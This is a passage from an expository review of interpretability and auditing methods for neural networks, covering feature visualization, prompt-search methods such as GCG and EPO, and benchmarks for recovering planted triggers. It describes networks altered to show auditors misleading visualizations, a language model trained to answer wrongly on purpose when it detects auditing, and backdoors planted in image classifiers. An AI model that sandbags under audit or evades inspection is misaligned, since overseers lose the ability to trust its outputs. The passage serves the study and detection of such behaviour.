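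Bykov and colleagues also use synthesised images to choose which units to inspect. They generate images for every unit in a layer, record how the other units respond, and flag units whose pattern of responses is unusual. To test this, they trained one network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then used five standard outlier detectors to pick out the ten digit logits. The detectors reached an average AUC of 0.89 with one version of the measure and 0.76 with another, compared with 0.80 using ordinary correlations between logits. In widely used ImageNet networks, the flagged units included some that appeared to detect watermarks with Chinese or Latin lettering. Such units are good candidates for a shortcut, although an unusual unit may instead have learned something useful that no other unit has.

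### Do the images help people predict a unit's behaviour?

An image can look meaningful without helping a person predict how the unit will respond to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well people make such predictions in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The references were either images synthesised with the 2017 method or photographs that activated the channel strongly.

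Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs had the advantage for both experts and lay people, and also for channels that researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret. Accuracy dropped to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs when participants saw a single reference image instead of nine. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but the second replicated the main findings of the first.

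This task may favour photographs for a reason that has little to do with understanding. Suppose a channel responds to grass and its most activating photographs all show cows on grass. A participant who wrongly concludes that it responds to cows will still choose a photograph of a cow, and will usually be right. Synthesised images are supposed to separate the cause of a channel's response from whatever happens to accompany it, and this task hardly tests that.

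*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that tests whether people can tell which part of an image activates a channel. The researchers made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different part of each with a square of grey-brown or a similar averaged colour. In one copy, the square was placed to lower the channel's activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who thinks a grass channel detects cows should wrongly choose the copy with the cow visible and the grass covered. The study recruited 323 people online and collected more than 12,000 trials.

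| References shown | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 82% | 67% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 92% | about the same as synthesised |

Every kind of reference helped, including photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, but none helped significantly more than another. Synthesised images were therefore no better at revealing the cause, which was supposed to be their strength. The gain over having no references was also modest. A rule that always picks the copy with the main object less covered scores 63% without any knowledge of the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the participants when they tried the task themselves, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the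 low scores.

The task itself may explain part of the difficulty. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part of the photograph that matters, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Performance also varied greatly between channels. A channel that responds to a yellow-and-black pattern was easy, but for others, neither the references nor the test photographs had an obvious theme.

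Newer methods make clearer pictures. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of synthesised images to those of real ones. In its user study, 58 participants judged how well each image fitted a given word and how well it fitted photographs that strongly activate the same neuron, and they described images in their own words. VITAL did better than the other methods on these tasks and on a separate choice task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated a version of the covered-square task with 174 participants to evaluate another method, MACO. Both the visualisation participants saw and the network they were judging significantly affected how often they chose correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class. Those are probably the easiest units to understand, so the result may not hold for channels in the middle of a network.

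Researchers also dispute whether the choice tasks measure understanding at all. Borowski and colleagues' setup can include photographs that barely activate a channel alongside ones that strongly activate it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating images all show corn. A participant can reject the test image containing corn without knowing what the channel responds to. As a control, the paper replaces the strongly activating references with almost uninformative images. If the task measured only understanding of the channel, accuracy should then fall to 50%. Accuracy above that would mean the usual scores overstate how much people have learned.

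### Networks that give misleading visualizations

The human studies assume that the synthesised image reflects what the unit responds to, even if people find it hard to interpret. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that this assumption can fail completely. They altered Inception V1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut.

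The alteration adds a small circuit to the network. One of its units is a classifier trained to tell photographs from images produced during feature visualization, which is easy because the search starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the signal from the feather unit and blocks the one from the doughnut unit, and it does the reverse when the input is a synthesised image. The search therefore receives gradients only from the doughnut unit.

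The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, so the network behaved almost normally on photographs. With the circuit attached to every unit in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%, but the visualizations belonged to the wrong classes. Geirhos and colleagues could also make them show the Mona Lisa. A second method needs no classifier. It adds units that are inactive on photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that synthesised images produce. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

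An auditor should therefore not rely on feature visualization when the network comes from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour. This particular circuit would probably fail if its classifier couldn't distinguish the auditor's images from photographs, and a diffusion model might generate such images. But a developer who knows the auditor's method could train a new classifier to detect the images it produces.

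Most networks have not been deliberately altered to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered Inception V1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They scored this similarity in each layer, with 1 set to the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 to that between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

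Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since units there respond to simple properties such as colour and texture, which are often strange in synthesised images. The low similarity in the middle layers is more worrying, because units there respond to parts of objects. The check covers only one visualization method and the output units of one network, but it is easy to repeat, and any method meant to show how a network processes photographs ought to pass it.

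Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the most and least activating inputs can reveal, even when a search finds them exactly. For example, the cow-and-camel model has the logit 0.5s + 2b, while a model that relies mainly on shape could have the logit 2s + 0.5b. Both logits reach their maximum of 2.5 for a cow on grass and their minimum of −2.5 for a camel on sand, so a perfect feature visualization gives identical results for the two models. Yet the models classify a cow on sand differently, with a logit of −1.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

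The theorems extend this to much broader classes of functions, including neural networks in general. Any rule that uses the two extreme inputs to predict the activation on other inputs will, for some function in the class, do no better than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation. A visualization can therefore suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm one. The theorems only rule out guarantees, so they don't imply that visualizations of ordinary networks usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method for exploration, together with examples from real data.

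### Searching over text

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The update used for images has no direct equivalent for tokens. Although a pixel can become slightly brighter, there is no token a small step from "sand" in the direction of the gradient.

Gradients can still suggest which token to try. The network represents each token internally as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's place and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this list by a matrix to get the numbers it works with. Because multiplication has a gradient, one backward pass gives a value g for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. The estimated effect of replacing token u with token v at position i is

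g(i, v) − g(i, u)

Suppose a prompt ends in "sand", and at that position g is 0.2 for "sand", 0.4 for "snow" and 1.5 for "grass". Switching to "grass" should raise the activation by about 1.3. This estimate extends a slope measured at one point across a large jump, so it can be badly wrong. The usual procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradients only to make a shortlist. It then runs the network on a sample of replacements from the shortlist and keeps the best. Researchers first developed GCG to find prompts that make chatbots give harmful answers.

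GCG tends to produce gibberish, the textual equivalent of noise. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty to discourage this and called the resulting method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It maximises

f(t) − λ · (mean cross-entropy of t)

for a prompt t. The cross-entropy of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, based on the tokens before it, so unlikely text has a high mean. Random 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, average 3.7, and a mean below 6 is within the ordinary range.

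One of their experiments looked for prompts after which Pythia-12B, an open language model, would predict "dog" as the next token, without letting the prompt contain that word. Here f is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of the most likely alternative. Taking three of the prompts they found and computing the objective for different values of λ shows what the penalty does:

| Beginning of the prompt | f | Mean cross-entropy | Objective at λ = 0.1 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 10 |
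|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those" | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| "canine not running is shown" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| "canine reading Bh triv" | 4.62 | 9.84 | **3.64** | −5.22 | −93.8 |

A different prompt is best in each column. Since nobody knows in advance which value of λ will give the most informative prompt, EPO searches with eight values at once. In each round, it makes 32 copies of each of its eight prompts, changes one token in each copy using the gradient shortlist, and runs the network on all 256. It then keeps the best prompt for each value of λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt so that the search doesn't get stuck. The result is a range of prompts from fluent but weakly activating to garbled but strongly activating.

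One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to the misspelling "exmaple". EPO also found unnatural combinations, such as "ie example", that activate it strongly. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which a search through existing text would rarely reveal because writers seldom use two of them in a row.

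The most activating prompts describe only part of what this neuron does. Phrases about examples account for nearly all activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. The search is also unreliable. Across 60 runs from different starting prompts, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run with a low maximum reveals little about a neuron.

### How well the text searches work

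*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for comparing such methods. In 205 of them, the target is a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is meant to correspond to one recognisable property, which makes it a better target than a neuron that responds to several. In another 500 tasks, the goal is to change a sentence in a short story so that a given word becomes more likely later on. The rest involve ten models with a planted trigger, a feature deliberately tied to unwanted behaviour during training.

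On the sparse autoencoder tasks, EPO achieved a higher activation than the best example from a large text collection in 95% of cases, counting only reasonably fluent prompts. It beat GPT-4o in 97%, even though GPT-4o received a description of each direction and examples of text that activates it. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might do better but would still depend on those descriptions. One description was misleading, and the prompts found with gradients showed that its direction responded mostly to the number 1.

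Graham and colleagues also improved EPO, which changes one token at a time and so can get stuck when a better prompt requires several changes at once. One of their variants periodically uses GPT-4o to rewrite the current prompts. Another keeps the most activating tokens and uses a second language model to fill in the text around them. This variant beat plain EPO on 60% of the directions.

On the story tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o did best, having been told which word to aim for. EPO sometimes satisfied the objective in an unintended way. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the goal was to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as a description of the plan. EPO inserted words about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. The prompt did change the model's prediction, so it is valid evidence of what affects that prediction, but it doesn't show how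 the model judges plans.

The planted triggers were the hardest to recover. When the trigger was a one-token password, EPO recovered it in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered any password of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the model's answer, so the gradient doesn't favour keeping the first correct token. EPO also failed to recover a broader trigger, which was any sign that someone was auditing the model. This trigger made the model deliberately answer science questions wrongly.

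The choice of target mattered a great deal. Graham and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the auditing trigger in the model's activations, then had EPO maximise the probe's direction instead of the logits of wrong answers. The resulting prompts produced the deliberate wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this shows only that the search can work with a good internal target. To discover an unknown trigger, an investigator would first have to find a suitable direction without knowing what it represents.

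Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, examined why the search often gets stuck. They took prompts from GCG runs and compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the actual effect of each replacement. Tokens with the best gradients were only slightly more likely to improve the prompt than others on the shortlist, though they accounted for most of the largest improvements. Many good replacements had poor gradients. Runs from the same starting prompt also reached very different final activations, with a typical spread equal to 20% of the highest activation found in real text.

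Their method, ADAPT, addresses each of these problems. It first builds several groups of prompts, without using gradients, from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then alternates between replacing tokens based on gradients and replacing them based on the model's own predictions, and keeps the groups separate so that a prompt that does well early cannot displace all the others. On 486 sparse autoencoder directions from the language model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found a more activating prompt than GCG for 70% of them and than EPO for 79%.

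Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether fluency helps, by adding a penalty like EPO's to GCG, with λ between 0.3 and 9, on 50 mostly difficult directions. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how clearly each prompt showed the property its direction stands for. A penalty with λ = 1 made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG prompts, activation correlated with rating (0.645), and prompts with higher activations than every example from real text were nearly always interpretable, even if they weren't fluent. ADAPT does use a penalty, but applies most of it late in the search, when it can no longer keep the search from reaching a good prompt.

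GCG beat EPO on 63% of directions in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92% in ContextBench. The results probably differ mainly because ContextBench counts only prompts within a range of fluency that most GCG outputs miss, while Cardoso and colleagues compare raw activations. Which comparison matters depends on the purpose. A garbled prompt full of words about magnets is good enough for learning what a direction responds to, but testing whether a model will misbehave in use requires a prompt that resembles something a person might write.

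### From what excites a unit to what changes a decision

An input that excites a unit shows what the unit responds to, but not whether the network's answer depends on the unit. A search aimed at a grass unit will produce a convincing picture of grass even if the unit has no effect on that answer. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that easily understood units may play a smaller role than others. If so, the clearest pictures could be the least relevant.

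A unit with a large weight doesn't settle the matter either, because a synthesised image changes other units too. Augustin and colleagues compared their images with those from an older method, which starts from a photograph and changes its pixels to maximise a neuron associated with the background of some class. The older method achieved higher activations but mostly lowered the network's confidence in the class. Unnatural patterns elsewhere in the image are a more likely reason for the drop than the background itself, although the images alone might suggest that the background counts against the class.

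DiG-IN's neuron counterfactuals come closer to testing reliance. The method starts from a real photograph and generates two versions, one that raises a neuron's activation and one that lowers it, with a penalty for changing the object itself. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. For "prairie chicken", the same procedure added or removed dry grass. The animals barely changed, but the network's confidence in the class changed greatly. Each pair of images is a counterfactual test of a feature found using the gradient, and the change in confidence is evidence that the network relies on that feature.

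Augustin and colleagues tested whether such a feature is enough by itself. They altered photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to maximise activation along an internal direction linked to "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and no part of a shark appeared, but the network now classified the pictures as "great white shark". Similar tests could cover many more directions if researchers first ranked the directions by their effect on the decision, as some now do with sparse autoencoders.

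Another way to close the gap is to target the network's output from the start. DiG-IN can generate an image that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another does not. One comparison paired a standard ImageNet classifier with a version of CLIP that classifies images by matching them to class names. The generated images showed that CLIP labels a waffle "waffle iron", a stone bridge "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs that produced the same mistakes. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

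To find out which feature of the bridge made CLIP misclassify the viaducts, Augustin and colleagues generated the smallest realistic change to each image that would make CLIP classify it correctly. The main difference was the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by arch shape rather than by material. In a user study, participants judged 76% of images edited this way realistic, compared with 40% for an earlier method, and agreed in 89% of cases that mainly the object had changed. However, the stonework may have changed along with the arch, so a further test would need to vary only the arch.

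## Adversarial features and the test of finding planted triggers

A successful adversarial attack changes the network's answer, but the change it makes to the input usually looks like noise, so a tester learns little about which features the network relies on. Feature visualization can produce a clear picture of something that has no effect on the answer. Some methods try to avoid both problems by restricting an adversarial attack to changes that a person could recognise and describe.

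### Attacks that a person can describe

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built such an attack around BigGAN, an image generator. Their method generates a small square picture, pastes it into photographs of one class, and adjusts the generator's internal activations until the classifier assigns the photographs to a chosen target class. In its basic form, it minimises

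E[−log p_y(A(x, δ, t, l)) + R]

Here δ is the change to the generator's activations, and A(x, δ, t, l) is photograph x with the resulting patch transformed by t and pasted in at location l. p_y is the probability the classifier gives the target class y, and R penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. E is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations.

The averaging favours patches that work almost anywhere over patterns that exploit the exact pixels of a single photograph. Suppose one patch raises the target's probability to 99% on one photograph but to 5% on three others, while a second patch raises it to 60% on all four. The average of −log p_y is 2.25 for the first patch and 0.51 for the second, so the search favours the second.

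The patches covered a sixteenth of the image. Pasting in a small photograph of the target class gave that class a mean probability of only 0.24%, so the classifier does not simply output the class of whatever is in the patch. Casper and colleagues also printed their ten best patches and photographed each one beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The mean probability of the target class in these photographs was 31%, more than half of what it was when the patches were inserted digitally.

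The easiest way to make a classifier output "fly" may be to draw a fly, which reveals nothing unexpected. The method therefore has optional penalties to favour patches that look realistic and clearly resemble a class other than the target. A second classifier measures this resemblance.

These penalties could hide some shortcuts. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a second classifier trained on similar photographs may well label a patch of plain grass as a cow. The penalty would then steer the search away from grass, the feature the tester needs to see.

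### The copy/paste test

A generated patch may look like coloured balls but fool the classifier through a fine pattern hidden in it. The copy/paste test checks for this by replacing the patch with a natural image of the suspected feature. Casper and colleagues generated patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies, and these patches showed colourful circles. They guessed that a real object with coloured circles would have the same effect, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier gave "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph and "fly" 97% for the new one. The correct label for the new photograph could be "bee" or "traffic light" but not "fly", so the test has a simple oracle.

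The patches also depend on the photographs they are applied to. Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies differed from those that made it label traffic lights as flies. Feature visualization of the "fly" logit has no starting class, so it cannot show that a feature matters only in combination with a bee. Casper and colleagues found no sign that feature visualization suggested useful features for making a classifier mistake Indian elephants for African ones.

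They offered these experiments as a proof of concept, and the results are selective. For most pairs of classes, they tried ten natural images, then reported the six photographs out of 50 on which the target's probability rose most. This shows that the classifier makes such mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

A pasted square also covers part of the photograph and adds four sharp edges, so the two images differ in more than the traffic light. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size in the same place would help separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of covering part of the bee.

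### Automating the search with SNAFUE

In the original copy/paste test, a person has to look at the patches, guess what they show and find suitable natural images. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated these steps in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An image's embedding here is the list of activations it produces in the network's second-to-last layer. The final layer produces similar outputs for images with similar embeddings, even if the images look different to a person.

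For each pair of a source class and a target class, SNAFUE works as follows:

1. Generate ten adversarial patches that make the classifier mistake the source class for the target.
2. Compute the embeddings of these patches and of 265,457 natural images.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose embeddings are closest to those of any patch, leaving out images for which the target is already among the classifier's ten most likely classes.
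4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random locations, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The embeddings of the natural images need to be computed only once. Comparing embeddings just has to produce a good shortlist, because the final step tests each image's actual effect. The exclusion in step 3 has the same drawback as the penalties above. It removes images of grass if the network already ranks "cow" among their likely labels.

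SNAFUE found working images for all nine of the ImageNet copy/paste attacks that earlier researchers had designed by hand, and in most cases the images showed features similar to those in the original attacks. Casper and colleagues then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five the network most often confused it with. They counted an image as successful on a photograph if pasting it in made the classifier give the target class. Of the 50,000 images SNAFUE selected, 6.9% succeeded on at least half the photographs, compared with 10.4% of similarly screened patches cut from pictures of the target class.

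Many of the results are easy to describe. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope makes the classifier label it a carton, and pasting a young child into a picture of a bicycle built for two makes it label the bicycle a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute both mistakes to biases in the training data, which is plausible, since cats like boxes and children ride tricycles. They attribute other mistakes to the way the network represents images, such as the label "fiddler crab" when a red or orange car is pasted in. The pasted images alone can't distinguish these explanations. That would require checking the training data, for example by counting the cats in photographs of cartons.

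The search did much worse when the classes had little in common. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects. They chose these classes because of the danger of a car failing to detect pedestrians. Only one of the 1,000 selected images succeeded on at least half the photographs. For 87 of the 100 pairs, some image succeeded on at least one photograph, but that is easy to achieve with ten images and 50 photographs per pair.

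### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the full list of features that an ordinary network relies on, so it is hard to tell how many of them a method misses. Planted triggers, which security researchers call trojans or backdoors, provide a known answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes over ImageNet with a few altered examples. They used three types:

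- **Patches.** In one of every 3,000 images, they inserted a small picture and changed the label. A smiley emoji, for instance, led to "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** They redrew one of every 3,000 images in the style of another picture, such as one of jellybeans or wood grain, and changed the label.
- **Natural features.** They relabelled about one in 1,500 images that already contained some object. Pictures with a fork became "cicada".

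Half of the patch and style triggers each worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, and the training data also included the star on other objects with their correct labels. Planting the triggers lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

Natural-feature triggers most resemble real shortcuts, because the training images contain no artificial mark, only an object paired with a label. They were also the weakest triggers, producing the planted answer in 31–43% of test images, compared with 92–98% for patches and 82–100% for styles.

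The researchers compared nine ways of synthesising or finding a trigger. One of them, *TABOR* (2019), came from research on detecting planted triggers. It reconstructs a trigger by searching for a pattern that changes the network's answer, with extra penalties, including one on the pattern's size. TABOR was a response to an earlier tool, Neural Cleanse, which almost completely failed when triggers varied in size, shape and location.

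Four of the others were versions of feature visualization. Two targeted the logit of the planted answer, and two targeted the ten inner units that raised this logit most when their activations doubled. For each target, one version represented the image as a sum of waves, as in the 2017 method, and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. An "adversarial patch" method changed the pixels of a patch directly. The last three were SNAFUE, robust feature-level adversaries, and a new version of robust feature-level adversaries that retrains the generator instead of adjusting its activations.

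Each method produced ten images per trigger. Survey participants saw the ten images and chose which of eight options the images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 triggers |
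|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, inner units, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, target logit, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, inner units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization, target logit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
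| The same with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No single method helped people identify the trigger more than half the time on average. Showing all the images together did best, but its lead of two percentage points over robust feature-level adversaries is not statistically significant.

The averages don't show how much the results varied between triggers. For the fork, 98% of participants chose correctly with robust feature-level adversaries but only 1% did with the retrained generator, although the two methods are closely related. For the strawberry patch, the retrained generator did better, with 69% against 10%. Casper and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several methods together rather than look for one that always works.

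However, people who saw all the images had trouble telling which ones to trust. For each of the 12 triggers, they did worse than people who saw only the images from the most helpful method for that trigger. Choosing the best method for each trigger would have given an average of 72%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the choice is made after seeing the results, but the gap suggests that a way of checking the candidates would help more than another source of candidates. One such check would be to paste each suspected object into photographs, as in the copy/paste test.

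Feature visualization's score also depended heavily on how the search represented images. With the same target logit, it scored 12% using waves and 37% using a CPPN. Targeting inner units instead of the logit was no better with waves and worse with a CPPN. Casper and colleagues think inner units didn't help because a network usually recognises a trigger through many units at once, and pictures of single units also show features unrelated to the trigger.

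SNAFUE did well on natural features and poorly on patches. Its natural images did not include the exact patches, which could explain some of the failures but not all of them. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, in an experiment described in the appendix of *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, SNAFUE put the right one among its ten final images in only two of four cases. Its images can also be hard to interpret. For one pair of dog breeds, they showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was not possible to tell from the images alone which of these mattered.

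No method revealed the style triggers, probably because a style is spread over the whole image, whereas most of these methods produce something that looks like an object. Style triggers were among the most reliable at changing the network's answer, so a strong trigger isn't necessarily easy for people to identify. TABOR scored highest on styles, at 27%, but its images looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

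Multiple choice can thus make a failed method look successful. It also shows participants the right answer among eight options, a list that someone auditing a real network doesn't have. Casper and colleagues mention two other limits: 12 triggers are few, and networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary faults. The survey is also hard to automate. When they had CLIP match the images to the options, its mean confidence in the right one didn't exceed 21% for any method.

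Even so, the synthesis methods did fairly well given how little information they had. The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the trigger, and most of these did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector.

### The 2024 competition

A public competition then used the same network. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists its two tasks as beating the 49% record with a new method and identifying four more natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four new methods, one of which set a new record. The winner, RFLA-Gen2, improves on the retrained generator by penalising patches that resemble the target class and by using differences between the predictions of the altered network and an unaltered one.

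The runner-up, FEUD, synthesises a patch, has another model describe it, and then redraws it using a diffusion model guided by the description. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists FEUD's recognition rates, which average 45%. This is slightly below the 47% that robust feature-level adversaries had already reached, so the competition produced only one clear advance.

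FEUD's images were the most realistic in the competition, but they can still mislead, because a diffusion model makes a vague pattern look like something definite, whether or not the network responds to that thing. FEUD's description of the clownfish patch correctly mentioned a clownfish, and 92% of participants chose the right option. For the jellybean style, FEUD described a dog sitting in a basket with a cake. It described the apple trigger as a blue and green object in someone's hands, and only 3% of participants recognised it.

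Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization, uses weak penalties so that the images stay closer to what the network has learned. In tests, maximising the logit tended to bring out the ordinary features of the target class and hide the planted trigger. Changing the objective reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Maximising the logit could also hide a real shortcut when the network uses many legitimate features as well.

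The secret triggers were a better imitation of a real audit, because entrants had to name the object themselves instead of choosing from eight options. The answers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and entrants had one guess for each:

| Method | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 |
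| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs tests words instead of generating images. It uses CLIP to translate each word in a list into a direction in the network's activations, then uses the gradient to measure how strongly that direction affects a class. It keeps the words that have a stronger effect in the altered network than in an ordinary ImageNet network.

Both methods that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. This works well for detecting deliberate tampering but helps less with natural shortcuts, because networks trained on the same photographs may share a shortcut, and comparing them will then not reveal it. DeepXplore has the same limitation.

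Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now use several methods to find patch and natural-feature triggers, but that style triggers are still hard to find. They add that the style triggers may be too hard for survey participants to interpret, whichever method produces the images.

### Weaker triggers and unplanned ones

The report by Reese and colleagues covers TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Unlike the survey's task, its main detection task only required a detector to decide whether someone had planted a trigger in a network, not to produce a picture or phrase that a person could recognise. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion, which TABOR uses, arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. They also note that the triggers it recovers can be difficult to interpret.

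Some of the programme's experiments address the worry that planted triggers are unusually strong. In one, the researchers tested detectors developed for language models with reliable triggers on models whose triggers often failed. For models that answer questions about a text, detection was almost as good as before, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. For larger language models, the four best detectors had achieved a perfect AUC of 1, but their results varied widely on a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A detector that scores well on strong triggers may therefore miss weak ones, though these experiments measured detection in text and not people's ability to recognise a feature in images.

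The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise without tampering when a network learns a shortcut from its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Natural trojans make sabotage harder to prove, because finding a working trigger doesn't show that anyone planted it, but they are exactly what a tester looking for shortcuts wants to find. Since a natural shortcut has no list of options and no known answer, the tester has to confirm it by changing the suspected feature and checking that nothing else in the image could explain the result.

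## Editing one attribute at a time with a generative model

A visual counterfactual is the smallest realistic change to an image that makes a classifier switch to another class. If a classifier labels a photograph "cow" but switches to "camel" when the grass is replaced with sand, this suggests that it relies on the background. DiG-IN's altered viaduct images, which differed from the originals mainly in the shape of the arch, were visual counterfactuals.

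### The objective

Most methods search for a new image x′ that minimises the sum of three terms:

−log p_t(x′) + λ·d(x, x′) + μ·R(x′)

Here p_t is the probability the classifier gives to the target class t, d is the distance from the original image x, and R is a penalty that grows as the image looks less realistic. λ and μ weight the last two terms.

The cow-and-camel model shows how the first two terms work against each other. Suppose the search starts from a clear cow on grass (s = 1, b = 1), lowers the "cow" logit directly, and measures distance as the sum of squared changes. It then minimises 0.5s + 2b + λ[(1 − s)² + (1 − b)²]:

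| λ | Shape s | Background b | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.44 | cow |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 | cow |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | camel |

If λ is too high, the search stops before the answer changes. At 0.75 the answer changes, and the image shows a slightly camel-like cow on ground that is more sand than grass. Someone comparing the two pictures would see that the animal and the ground are both different, but could not tell whether both differences were needed to change the answer.

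Editing one attribute at a time shows which attribute a model relies on. In the earlier examples, changing only the background was enough to change this model's answer, but changing only the shape was not.

### Why plain gradients produce noise

On real images, the distance term can lead to the wrong kind of change. In a colour image with 150,528 numbers, like the one in the earlier example, shifting each number by 1% of its range gives a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. Shifting half of them by 30%, as a switch from grass to sand might, gives about 82. If both changes alter the classifier's answer, a search that follows the pixel gradients and minimises distance will produce the first, which looks like faint noise.

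A good counterfactual therefore has to stay close to the original and resemble the images the network was trained on. As Delzer and Bender point out, a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training images is highly unpredictable, so a search that ignores realism ends in an adversarial example.

Diffusion-based methods build realism into the search. Instead of pixels, they adjust a latent input z, and minimise

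−log p_t(D(z)) + λ·d(x, D(z))

where D(z) is the image that a diffusion model produces from z. As in DiG-IN, the gradient passes back through the diffusion model, which rarely produces pure noise.

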